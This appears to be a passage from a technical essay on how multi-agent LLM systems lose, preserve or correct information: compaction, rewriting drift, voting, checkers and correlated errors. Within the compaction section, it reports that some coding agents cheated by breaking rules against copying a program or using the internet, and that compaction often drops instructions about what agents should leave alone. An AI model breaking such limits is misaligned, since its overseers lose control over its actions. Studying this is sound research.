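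If a single item had to pass through ten such summaries, its chance of survival would be 0.571^10, or about 1 in 270. Hardware error rates are far below this rate of loss. However, the 57 per cent measures what an agent mentions, not what the system still holds. A search result that the agent ignores remains in its context and may also be in a file on disk, and the agent can run the search again. Some results were useless, and He concedes that ignoring them still lowers C. The model also assumes that C is the same at every level and that items survive independently, though real summaries probably drop related items together. The measurements therefore show that agents stop using most of what they read, but not how much of it the system has lost.

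### Rewriting drifts towards what the models expect

Agents are more clearly at risk of losing information if each receives only the previous agent's version of a text, as in the children's game of telephone. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations by language models. Longer chains distorted the information more, and adding languages or models often increased the distortion. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared original texts with versions produced by 100 rounds of rewriting. Human readers found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, but these texts contained poorer factual information and fewer points of view.

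A small example shows how this can make the long run predictable. Suppose a message gives Tuesday or Thursday as the day of a meeting, and each agent rewrites it for the next. An agent changes Thursday to Tuesday 4 per cent of the time, and Tuesday to Thursday 1 per cent of the time. One chain starts with Tuesday and another with Thursday. With each rewrite, the difference between their chances of giving Tuesday shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.95. After 100 rewrites, the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, and both chains give Tuesday about 80 per cent of the time, because 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. A forecaster who knows the two error rates can therefore estimate these chances without knowing the original message.

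Psychologists have studied such chains with human learners. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites models of this process, called iterated learning, which predict that a chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. Something similar can happen when each AI model trains on the previous one's output, although training changes the models themselves and ordinary message passing does not. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), runs with five different random seeds became more alike over ten generations. The average difference between their output distributions fell from 0.042 to 0.019, where 0 means identical. Early accidents of sampling therefore mattered less over time, though the runs still differed.

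Experiments in which agents only rewrite text have had mixed results. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) summarises one in which the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of texts converged to steady values over successive rewrites. These properties are broad, so a text could reach the usual level of positivity and still keep a specific fact, such as the correct day for a meeting. The same review describes loops that stabilise under some instructions and keep changing under others.

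The wording of the instruction can also affect how much information survives. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) notes that earlier telephone experiments told agents to relay messages "as accurately as possible", which may have inflated the measured retention. It compared that instruction, in chains of 15 agents, with a plain request to relay the message and a request to relay it inaccurately. A rate of forgetting measured in one experiment may therefore fail to predict how much agents with a different prompt forget.

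### Conversations settle into a model's usual manner

In a conversation, each model can still read the earlier turns, so information is lost less automatically than in a relay, but long exchanges between models often come to resemble one another. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, so that similar replies lie close together. When two copies of the same model debated each other, their replies gradually moved into a region typical of that model. This also happened when the debaters had no assigned side, and runs with three different random seeds ended in similar regions.

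The paper also reports a separation score above 1 for every model, but this adds little. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. That average always includes both models' spread, so the score could not fall below 1 even if the two regions coincided.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku changed less than its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed a lot. Knowing which models are in a conversation therefore helps to predict its style, such as how much the models flatter each other or comment on the conversation itself.

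Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average before comparing replies, which removes the topic from the measurement, so the results don't show that the models forget what they were talking about. The models' positions give some evidence about how much a conversation depends on its start. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side they had to defend, so the assigned role gradually lost influence. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive, but it also leaned that way when it had no assigned side.

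The paper summarises two more extreme cases. In one, repeated paraphrasing led to a cycle of two versions that alternated indefinitely. Such a cycle is easy to forecast once it starts, but the original text may determine which two versions it contains. In the other, reported by Anthropic in 2025, more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into a sparse exchange of symbols. This is strong evidence that different openings can lead to similar endings, but those models had no task and no outside records to consult.

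### Summaries merge different histories

Agents that work for hours produce more text than fits in their context windows. Their software then usually has the model summarize the context, deletes the original and continues from the summary, a procedure called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

*KVMem* (2026) expresses the loss in mathematical form. If C is the procedure that turns a history into a summary, there can be two different histories H₁ and H₂ with

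C(H₁) = C(H₂).

There are far fewer possible summaries than possible histories, so some histories must share a summary. Once only that summary remains, nobody can tell from it which of them took place. In 4,892 compactions in logs of two coding agents, He found that the new context had a median of 15.2 per cent as many tokens as the old one. The 1,000-token window considered earlier has about 10^4,699 possible contents, but a 152-token summary with the same vocabulary has only about 10^714. Most of these texts are gibberish, and sensible text contains repetition that a summary can remove harmlessly, so the real loss is smaller than the count suggests.

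In a direct test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs into a model's context and had the model compress them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 8 correctly and said that it no longer had the other 12, so the compression deleted facts without corrupting those that remained. Predicting which facts will be lost is also hard. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries became less stable as contexts grew longer.

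Instructions can disappear in the same way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a finished program that they could run but not read, and asked them to write another that behaved the same way. The first message also included three rules: don't copy the program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After that, the rules stayed in the context only if each summary repeated them. Later summaries built on earlier ones, so a rule left out once could not be recovered. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

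Models differed widely in how many rules their summaries left out. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the rise over time could therefore come from which models were still producing summaries late in a run. The agents that cheated started cheating before their first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they began.

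Compaction thus clearly erases information from the context. It happens often in long runs, affects the text that guides the agent, and can't be undone using the summary. If agents kept only summaries, they would quickly lose information about their past.

### A million steps without an error

Other experiments show that unreliable agents can preserve information almost perfectly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models, working alone, almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

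MAKER works as follows:

1. It gives each move to a new agent. The agent's prompt contains a general strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks. The agent replies with the next move and the arrangement that results.
2. It asks several agents for the same move and counts identical replies as votes. Voting continues until one reply is k votes ahead of every other. The winning arrangement then goes into the prompt for the next move.
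3. It discards suspect replies before they count as votes. A reply is suspect if it is unusually long or doesn't follow the required format.

To see how well the voting works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that disagree with one another are less likely to win. Any series of votes in which the right answer wins contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) (1 − p)^n. Now swap right and wrong throughout the series. The wrong answer wins the new series, which has probability p^n (1 − p)^(n+k). The first probability is always p^k/(1 − p)^k times the second. Every winning series has exactly one such partner, so the total chances of a right and a wrong decision are in the same ratio. One answer eventually wins, so the two chances add up to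 1, and the chance of a right decision is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If the votes are right 99 per cent of the time, the results for the whole puzzle are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10^−4,577 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 3 × 10^−47 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
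| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

One more vote per move raises the chance of success from about a third to near certainty. This works because, as in error-correcting hardware, voting corrects errors at every step. A vote between complete solutions would fail, because almost every solution would contain many mistakes and hardly any two would agree.

For the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and required a lead of three votes (k = 3). The model's normal replies were wrong about once in 1,000 times, so this lead was enough to give the run about a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each of the 20 disks can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements, and specifying one takes about 32 bits. MAKER passed those 32 bits correctly through more than a million hand-overs.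 By comparison, a single bit with a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each hand-over loses half its correlation with its original value after 34 hand-overs.

One move, at step 10,241, was much harder than the rest and needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some agents instead mistook the bottom disk of a stack, number 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. Discarding suspect replies helped with this sort of shared mistake. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. When the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce.

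The experiment's conditions suited voting. The researchers specified the steps and the strategy in advance, and each step had one right answer that software could compare exactly. The errors were also nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. If p is below one half at any step, voting lowers the chance of a right answer there. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time, and one such step would probably ruin the run.

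In a preliminary test of a more general version, agents divided the problem into steps themselves and voted on each division. They multiplied five-digit numbers without errors and solved 95 per cent of six-digit problems. But multiplication has exact answers, unlike most decisions an agent makes in a negotiation or a market.

### Checkers make long chains affordable

Agents can correct errors without voting if they can recognise a wrong answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a rule for how much this helps. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the agent that produced the answer. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds start at 4 to 1. If a checker that accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per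 cent of wrong ones accepts the answer, the odds rise 19-fold to 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7 per cent. Acceptance by a second, independent checker of the same quality would raise them to 1,444 to 1.

Unlike voting, a checker can therefore help even if most of an agent's answers are wrong, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Software tests are useful checkers because checking a program's output is often much easier than writing the program. But if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent, the odds improve by less than the rule predicts.

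Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how many attempts each step needs for a chain to be reliable. If agents can only repeat a step and compare the answers, the number of repeats per step has to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, at least in the worst case. With a perfect check after every step, the agents can retry until they pass, and the number of attempts per step stays the same however long the chain is.

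Checks also cost something, so it may be cheaper to make them less often. Suppose that a chain has n steps and each goes wrong with probability ε. The agents check after every k steps, at a cost of c model calls, and redo the whole segment if the check fails. A segment is correct with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes (1 − ε)^−k attempts on average, and the expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^−k.

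Suppose a task has 16 steps, with an error rate of 4.9 per cent per step, and each check takes one call. Checking after every step uses about 34 calls in total. Checking once at the end uses about 38, because most full runs fail, and checking after every fourth step uses 24.4.

The researchers tested this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, on chains of arithmetic with numbers of up to 16 digits. With a check after every fourth step, the measured cost was 24.2. In a further test on 100 new chains, 99 succeeded with this policy, compared with 51 of 100 without checks. But the checker was an ordinary program that could calculate the correct result itself, so these tests confirm the formula for the cost but don't show how to find a good checker for harder work.

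A second test used a language model as the checker. Each chain consisted of 16 mathematics problems, each depending on the previous answer. When agents received only the information needed for each problem and a checker reviewed their answers, they got every answer right in all 70 chains. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it got every answer right in 64 of them. The two methods also divide the work differently, so the checker may not explain all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so an average can hide a few very difficult steps.

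### Exact records decide what survives

MAKER and the rewriting chains both pass text between unreliable language models. The main difference is that MAKER's agents pass on an exact list of disks, and software can check whether two lists are identical. An agent that summarises a report has no such standard, because "sales rose strongly" and "sales rose by 14 per cent" may both be good summaries of the same page. Once the first has replaced the second, later agents cannot recover the number by voting.

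Most practical systems use both kinds of text. They summarise conversations but keep programs, tables and documents in files. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instructions used by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Under these instructions, one model writes a summary that another can continue from, and the second model can also use the tools in the state the first left them. The second model therefore still has access to the first model's files exactly as they were written.

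Salle and colleagues found that compaction removed many rules but on the whole hardly affected the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, even after many compactions. The scores held up because the agents could reread their own programs and notes from the disk, whereas the rules existed only in the context. In the test with drug facts, an external database returned all 20 facts correctly after the summary had lost 12.

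In one version of their experiment, Salle and colleagues saved the full context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model scored better with the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to do worse. Agents may rarely consult such a file, or may gain little from it. But the file is still part of the system's state, like the unread log of coin tosses, so a forecaster can't treat its contents as erased.

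How much a group of agents forgets therefore depends heavily on its design. Agents that exchange only short summaries, with no files and no access to old messages, could forget their past within a few dozen hand-overs. Agents that share a code repository or a database can keep exact records for as long as the storage lasts, and every agent that joins later can start from them. Errors in these records, such as a wrong price, persist as reliably as correct entries, and every agent that reads them may act on them.

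Some designers use forgetting for this reason. In He's model, an error in a temporary agent's context disappears when that agent finishes, while an error in the main agent's context stays for the whole task. If 2 per cent of items are wrong, a main agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of avoiding every error. If it reads ten summaries with the same error rate, the chance is 82 per cent. The preprint notes that this calculation is harsh, because one wrong fact rarely ruins a task. Still, discarding information in some parts of a group may make other parts more reliable.

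### Reaching a goal and preserving a computation

Some corrections make agents harder to forecast because they prevent the erasure that the theorems require, but others make the outcome easier to forecast.

Suppose a team of agents has to write a program that passes a fixed set of tests. The agents may begin with different drafts and make different mistakes, but they keep revising until the tests pass. A forecaster who knows the tests and knows that the team usually succeeds can predict how the program will behave on them without following the revisions. Correction towards a goal removes the influence of earlier accidents, much as repeated rewriting does, except that the designers choose the endpoint. The forecast covers only what the tests measure, because two programs that both pass may behave differently in other ways.

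At each move, MAKER's voting restores the arrangement that should have followed from the previous one. Different arrangements have different correct successors, so the voting has to keep billions of possible arrangements distinct. The puzzle's result was easy to predict only because the strategy in the prompt was known to move the whole stack to the right peg.

The voting rule doesn't depend on that strategy. The prompt could contain another program's instructions, with its current memory in place of the disks. The agents could carry out that program too, as long as each step is simple enough for most votes to be right and the memory fits in the prompt or in a reliable file. If the program searched for the key to an encrypted file, voting would preserve every step of the search, and the forecaster would have no easier way to learn whether it will find the key than running the search. Reliable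 agents are therefore as predictable as the procedure they follow. No experiment has tried this with an arbitrary program, but the method works best on simple steps with exact answers.

Agents in ordinary use fall between these cases. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. They used a language model to identify 269 instructions and check whether each survived the next compaction, and 81 per cent did. Compaction lost 6 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but about 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a description of the product from the files it has already written, but those files may not show that it was told not to touch a certain folder. In a long session, it is therefore safer to predict that the finished program will have the requested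 features than that the agent will keep to its limits while writing it.

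## Correlated noise erases less but escapes voting

Many of the calculations so far assume that errors are independent. But AI agents may run the same model, read the same news and rent computers from the same company, so one event can disturb all of them at once. Correlated noise, meaning disturbances with a common cause, makes a group less reliable than noise that strikes a few agents at random would, but it often erases far less of what the group has stored.

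### A shared flip destroys less than one bit

Suppose a group of agents stores 1,000 random bits. In one version, noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.1 at each step. In the other, all 1,000 bits flip together with probability 0.1 at each step. Watching a single bit can't distinguish the two versions, because in both it flips one time in ten on average and has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value.

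To undo the independent flips, someone would need to know which bits had flipped. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q is the average number of bits it takes to record the outcome:

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For q = 0.1 this is 0.469, so 1,000 independent flips destroy 469 bits of information about the previous state. The shared flip destroys only 0.469 bits, because knowing whether it happened is enough to undo it.

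The same reasoning applies to other shared disturbances. Let X be the earlier state, Y the later state and Z the disturbance. The information lost is H(X | Y), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If Y and Z together determine X, then learning Z would remove all of that uncertainty. Z can't supply more information than its own entropy, so

H(X | Y) ≤ H(Z).

If every agent reads the same headline, chosen from a million possible ones, H(Z) is at most 20 bits. The headline may change what every agent does next. But if someone who knows the headline could still work out the group's earlier state from its later one, the group has lost at most 20 bits, even if it stores billions.

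The gap between the two kinds of flip widens over time. After 20 steps, independent flips leave only about a tenth of a bit of information about the original 1,000 bits. Shared flips erase at most one bit, because they cancel in pairs and their effect depends only on whether their number was odd or even. The other 999 bits survive indefinitely in the comparisons between bits, because a shared flip doesn't change whether two bits are equal.

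The agents can also keep computing. They set one bit aside as a reference and store each 0 as "same as the reference" and each 1 as "different". A shared flip reverses every bit, including the reference, so the comparisons don't change. The group can then run any program that fits in the other 999 bits without error, whatever the flip probability. Network cables similarly send a signal as the difference between two wires, which stays the same when interference affects both wires equally.

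### Hard forecasts survive inside the shock

Once the value of a shared shock is fixed, the agents follow a deterministic rule again, and the forecaster faces the same problem as before. Suppose that one piece of news arrives at the outset. It is A with probability q and B otherwise. The long-run distribution is then a mixture of two:

P = qP_A + (1 − q)P_B.

Let q be one half. After news A, the agents run the machine from the interval construction, which spends more than a third of its time in one region if a hidden computation outputs yes, and almost none if it outputs no. After news B, they never enter that region. Averaged over the two kinds of news, they spend more than a sixth of their time there in the yes case and almost none in the no case. Even a rough forecast of that fraction would therefore be enough to answer questions that are among the hardest in PSPACE. The news makes it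 uncertain which problem the agents will work on, but it doesn't make either problem easier.

Fresh shocks at every step need not make the system easier to predict either. With the reference bit, 1,000 bits under shared flips can do everything that 999 bits can do without noise, so the worst cases remain practically as hard to predict.

These arguments fail if the shock destroys information that nobody could recover by knowing about the shock. Suppose that a faulty update, with probability 0.1 per step, sets all 1,000 bits to 0. The entropy of this event is still only 0.469 bits, but it destroys 100 bits per step on average, because knowing that a wipe happened doesn't bring back what it wiped. The full bound therefore has a second term:

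H(X | Y) ≤ H(Z) + H(X | Y, Z).

Frequent wipes can make the long-run forecast easy. The group always restarts from the same blank state, so its long-run distribution depends only on what it does between wipes. A forecaster can run a copy from the blank state and weight the state after k steps by 0.1 × 0.9^k. Only about one run in 38,000 lasts 100 steps without a wipe, so simulating 100 steps gives nearly the whole distribution, however complicated the later behaviour would have been.

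The shortcut works only if wipes are frequent and complete. If a wipe happens every billion steps, the forecaster may have to simulate billions of steps. If a crash clears the agents' context windows but leaves their files, each run continues from whatever the files contain. Restoring a backup has much the same effect.

### Voting cannot remove a shared mistake

Majority voting cannot correct the shared flip, even though that flip erased so little. If three copies of a bit flip independently with probability 0.1, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they all flip together with the same probability, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy. A reference bit would fix this, but there is rarely an equivalent when several agents share a wrong answer.

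Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model in which each agent errs with probability e. With probability ρ, all agents copy a single result, right or wrong. Otherwise, they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then exactly ρ, and a majority vote of n agents is wrong with probability

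E(n) = ρe + (1 − ρ)B(n, e),

where B(n, e) is the chance that most of n independent agents err. More agents push B towards zero but don't affect ρe, the share of steps on which everyone copies a wrong result. With e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this floor is 1 per cent per step:

| Agents | Vote wrong, independent errors | 100 steps all right | Vote wrong, ρ = 0.2 | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
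| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 48% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 89% | 1.1% | 33% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 37% |

Voting still raises the success rate from under 1 per cent to about 37 per cent, but adding more agents can't raise it further. Requiring a bigger lead, as MAKER does, wouldn't help, because identical wrong answers reach any required lead immediately. MAKER succeeded because its agents' errors were nearly independent.

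Anchan and Sen prove that the floor depends on the pattern of shared errors, not just on e and ρ. With the values above, it can lie anywhere between 0 and about 4.5 per cent. Suppose that about a fifth of steps are tricky, that each agent independently gets a tricky step wrong 24 per cent of the time, and that no agent makes mistakes on the rest. The average error is still 5 per cent and the correlation still 0.2, but a large enough vote gets every step right. At the other extreme, slightly more than half of the agents fail on 4.5 per cent of steps, and a large vote gets nearly all of those steps wrong. The chance of 100 correct steps then falls to about 1 per cent.

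Agents can also share an input or the program that counts their votes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard warnings for nine chemical substances, ten times each. On substances with two or more warnings, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs, so it protected against the weaker models but did no better than the best one. The researchers calculate that a vote counter that failed 5 per cent of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model. If an earlier agent gave all three models the wrong page, voting could not help. Nine substances are too few to settle how the vote compares with the best model, but any such system will fail at least as often as its shared parts do.

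### A claim that fails its own bound

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They claim that agents that each err 5 per cent of the time can reach 3.4 errors per million actions by voting, a well-known standard in manufacturing, and that the system tolerates an error correlation of about 0.99.

Their own theorem contradicts the second claim. It bounds the error of the vote by the same expression as above, ρe + (1 − ρ)B. With 13 agents and independent errors, B is about 1.03 in a million. Setting the bound equal to the target and solving for ρ gives

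ρ = (3.4 × 10^−6 − B) / (e − B) ≈ 0.00005.

The bound therefore allows a correlation of about one in 20,000. The paper's formula instead has e − 3.4 × 10^−6 in the numerator, which gives one minus the right answer. That is the smallest share of cases in which the errors must be independent, but the paper presents it as the largest tolerable correlation. Its worked example uses 11 agents, which would make 5.8 errors per million even with fully independent errors, so the bound allows no correlation there.

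Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. Under their bound, this allows an error rate of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times their target. The true rate could be lower or higher, because the bound assumes one particular pattern of shared errors. They also report 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. At that rate, a million actions would contain only three or four errors, so confirming the figure with any precision would take several million actions.

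### Different models often make the same mistakes

Errors can survive a vote even among models from different companies, because those models also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

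Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting and would attract independent agents too. But the reason agents agree hardly matters for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, each with four options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

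The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75 per cent. But if 15 models each had that accuracy and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98 per cent of questions. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often produced a different one. The weakest models scored below 60 per cent and had equal votes, which may explain part of the gap. A few questions were also unfair, such as those about a document the models never received.

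Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had since been settled. The correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was much the same after Spiro removed 154 suspect questions. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is worth only

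n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. For three models and an average correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2.

Part of the correlation is unavoidable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, even on tosses of a fair coin, where no better forecast exists. But all three models also made the avoidable mistake of overestimating how often the answer would be yes. The Metaculus community did much better, with a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old models, so the exact correlations may not hold for their successors.

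Drawing several answers from one model helps even less than combining models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that accepted or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score and estimate how strongly these scores are correlated. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated samples from the same model and about 0.6 between different families of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). In their simplest model, if agents err 5 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the majority vote of an infinitely large committee is still wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

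Mixing very different models can reduce the correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. But the more independent panels did not always have the most accurate majority, because the leading models made fewer errors.

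### Pairs of models can hide a joint failure

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the agents err together. Suppose three agents each err half the time. If their errors are independent, all three err together on one task in eight. Now suppose the third errs only when exactly one of the other two does. Any two of them are still independent, but all three never err together. If the third instead errs only when the other two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, but all three err together on a quarter of tasks.

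Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counts joint failures directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Any method that chooses one of the models' answers, such as voting, can be right on at most 94.8 per cent of the 330 problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of language models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3 per cent. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

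The models also failed together more often when they had to write their own answers. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Some model will probably guess right from a list, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is in open-ended work, which is most of what agents do.

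### A large crowd can still surprise a forecaster

Shared errors also make a group's average behaviour harder to forecast. With 10,000 customers who each buy with probability one half, independent choices gave average sales of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. If their choices have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 500. By the formula above, the average of those 10,000 choices varies as much as the average of about 99 independent ones, and adding more customers would barely reduce that variation. A forecaster can recover most of the lost precision by observing the common cause, such as a news story that makes everyone slightly keener to buy.

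For AI agents, the common cause may be the model itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Combining the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

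The copies answered nearly independently on any one question, but their answers clustered around the wrong value. This shared error accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in errors across questions, so 30 answers were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Voting worked for MAKER, whose agents were also copies of one model, because most of them could find the right answer at nearly every step. After the copies discussed their estimates for three rounds, the spread within teams had fallen by 93 per cent, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

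Although this is bad for anyone who wants the right answer, it helps a forecaster who only wants to predict what the agents will say. If the forecaster can put the same question to the same model, one copy's answer gives a good idea of what the other 29 will answer.

Forecasting difficulty, reliability and averages therefore respond differently to a shared shock. Suppose that each of the 1,000 bits records whether an agent owns a certain share, and that 700 agents own it now. The table compares the three kinds of noise, each with a probability of 0.1 per step. Its second and third columns assume random bits, as before:

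| Noise | Information lost per step | Vote of three copies wrong | Owners after one step (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | 469 bits | 2.8% | 660 ± 9 |
| Shared flip | 0.47 bits | 10% | 660 ± 120 |
| Shared wipe | 100 bits | 5% | 630 ± 210 |

Independent flips destroy the most information in a single step, but they don't necessarily make the long-run forecast easier. With enough copies and a vote at every step, the agents can repair the damage and continue a hard computation. Voting can't correct a shared flip, which also makes the number of owners much less certain, but the computation can continue because the agents can read every bit relative to a reference. A shared wipe destroys less information per step than independent flips, but it can end the computation because it erases every copy at once, leaving the agents nothing to repair from unless they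 keep a backup that the wipe doesn't affect.

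## Adversarial and strategic perturbations

Random noise isn't directed at any outcome, so many of its effects cancel out. A million independent pushes of one millionth each, in random directions along a line, typically move a point by about one thousandth. Someone who chooses the pushes can point them all the same way and move the point by 1. An adversarial perturbation is a disturbance that someone chooses, within stated limits, to produce the worst outcome. For example, an attacker might alter messages between agents. Agents can also create strategic perturbations to serve their own aims, such as making random moves so that a rival can't predict them. The noise theorems cover neither kind, because they assume noise drawn anew each time from a known distribution.

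### An adversary may do nothing

An adversary seems unable to make forecasting easier, because it can always choose to leave the system alone. A forecasting method that works whatever the adversary does must therefore also work for the undisturbed system. If forecasting the undisturbed system is undecidable, forecasting it with an adversary is undecidable too.

The argument is correct if the forecaster has to predict the result of each thing the adversary might do. Suppose a forecaster receives the agents' programs and the adversary's, and has to say whether the agents will ever sell all their shares. One possible adversary program changes nothing, so the forecaster must also be able to answer this question for any undisturbed agents.

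But a regulator might ask whether any adversary could cause the sale. Doing nothing is only one of the adversary's options, so the answer can be yes even if the undisturbed agents would never sell. The answer need not reveal what the undisturbed agents would do, so it can be easier to find. Checking a guarantee that no adversary can cause the sale can be easier for the same reason, since it is the same question with yes and no swapped.

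In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) ask whether an adversary can make a Turing machine accept its input. Before every step, the adversary may rewrite any tape cells more than n places from the head. Only the machine's internal state and the 2n + 1 cells around the head matter, because the adversary can put anything in the others. When the head moves right, one cell leaves this window on the left, and a cell with a symbol the adversary chose enters on the right.

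With 10 internal states, three possible symbols and n = 5, there are 10 × 3^11 = 1,771,470 possible windows. A computer can list them, draw an arrow from each one to its possible successors, and check whether a path leads to acceptance. The same method works for every n, so by destroying the machine's distant memory, the adversary makes the question decidable even if the undisturbed machine is universal.

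A negative answer is useful because it also applies to every weaker adversary and to the undisturbed machine, while a positive answer may show only that the adversary is powerful.

### Arbitrarily weak adversaries

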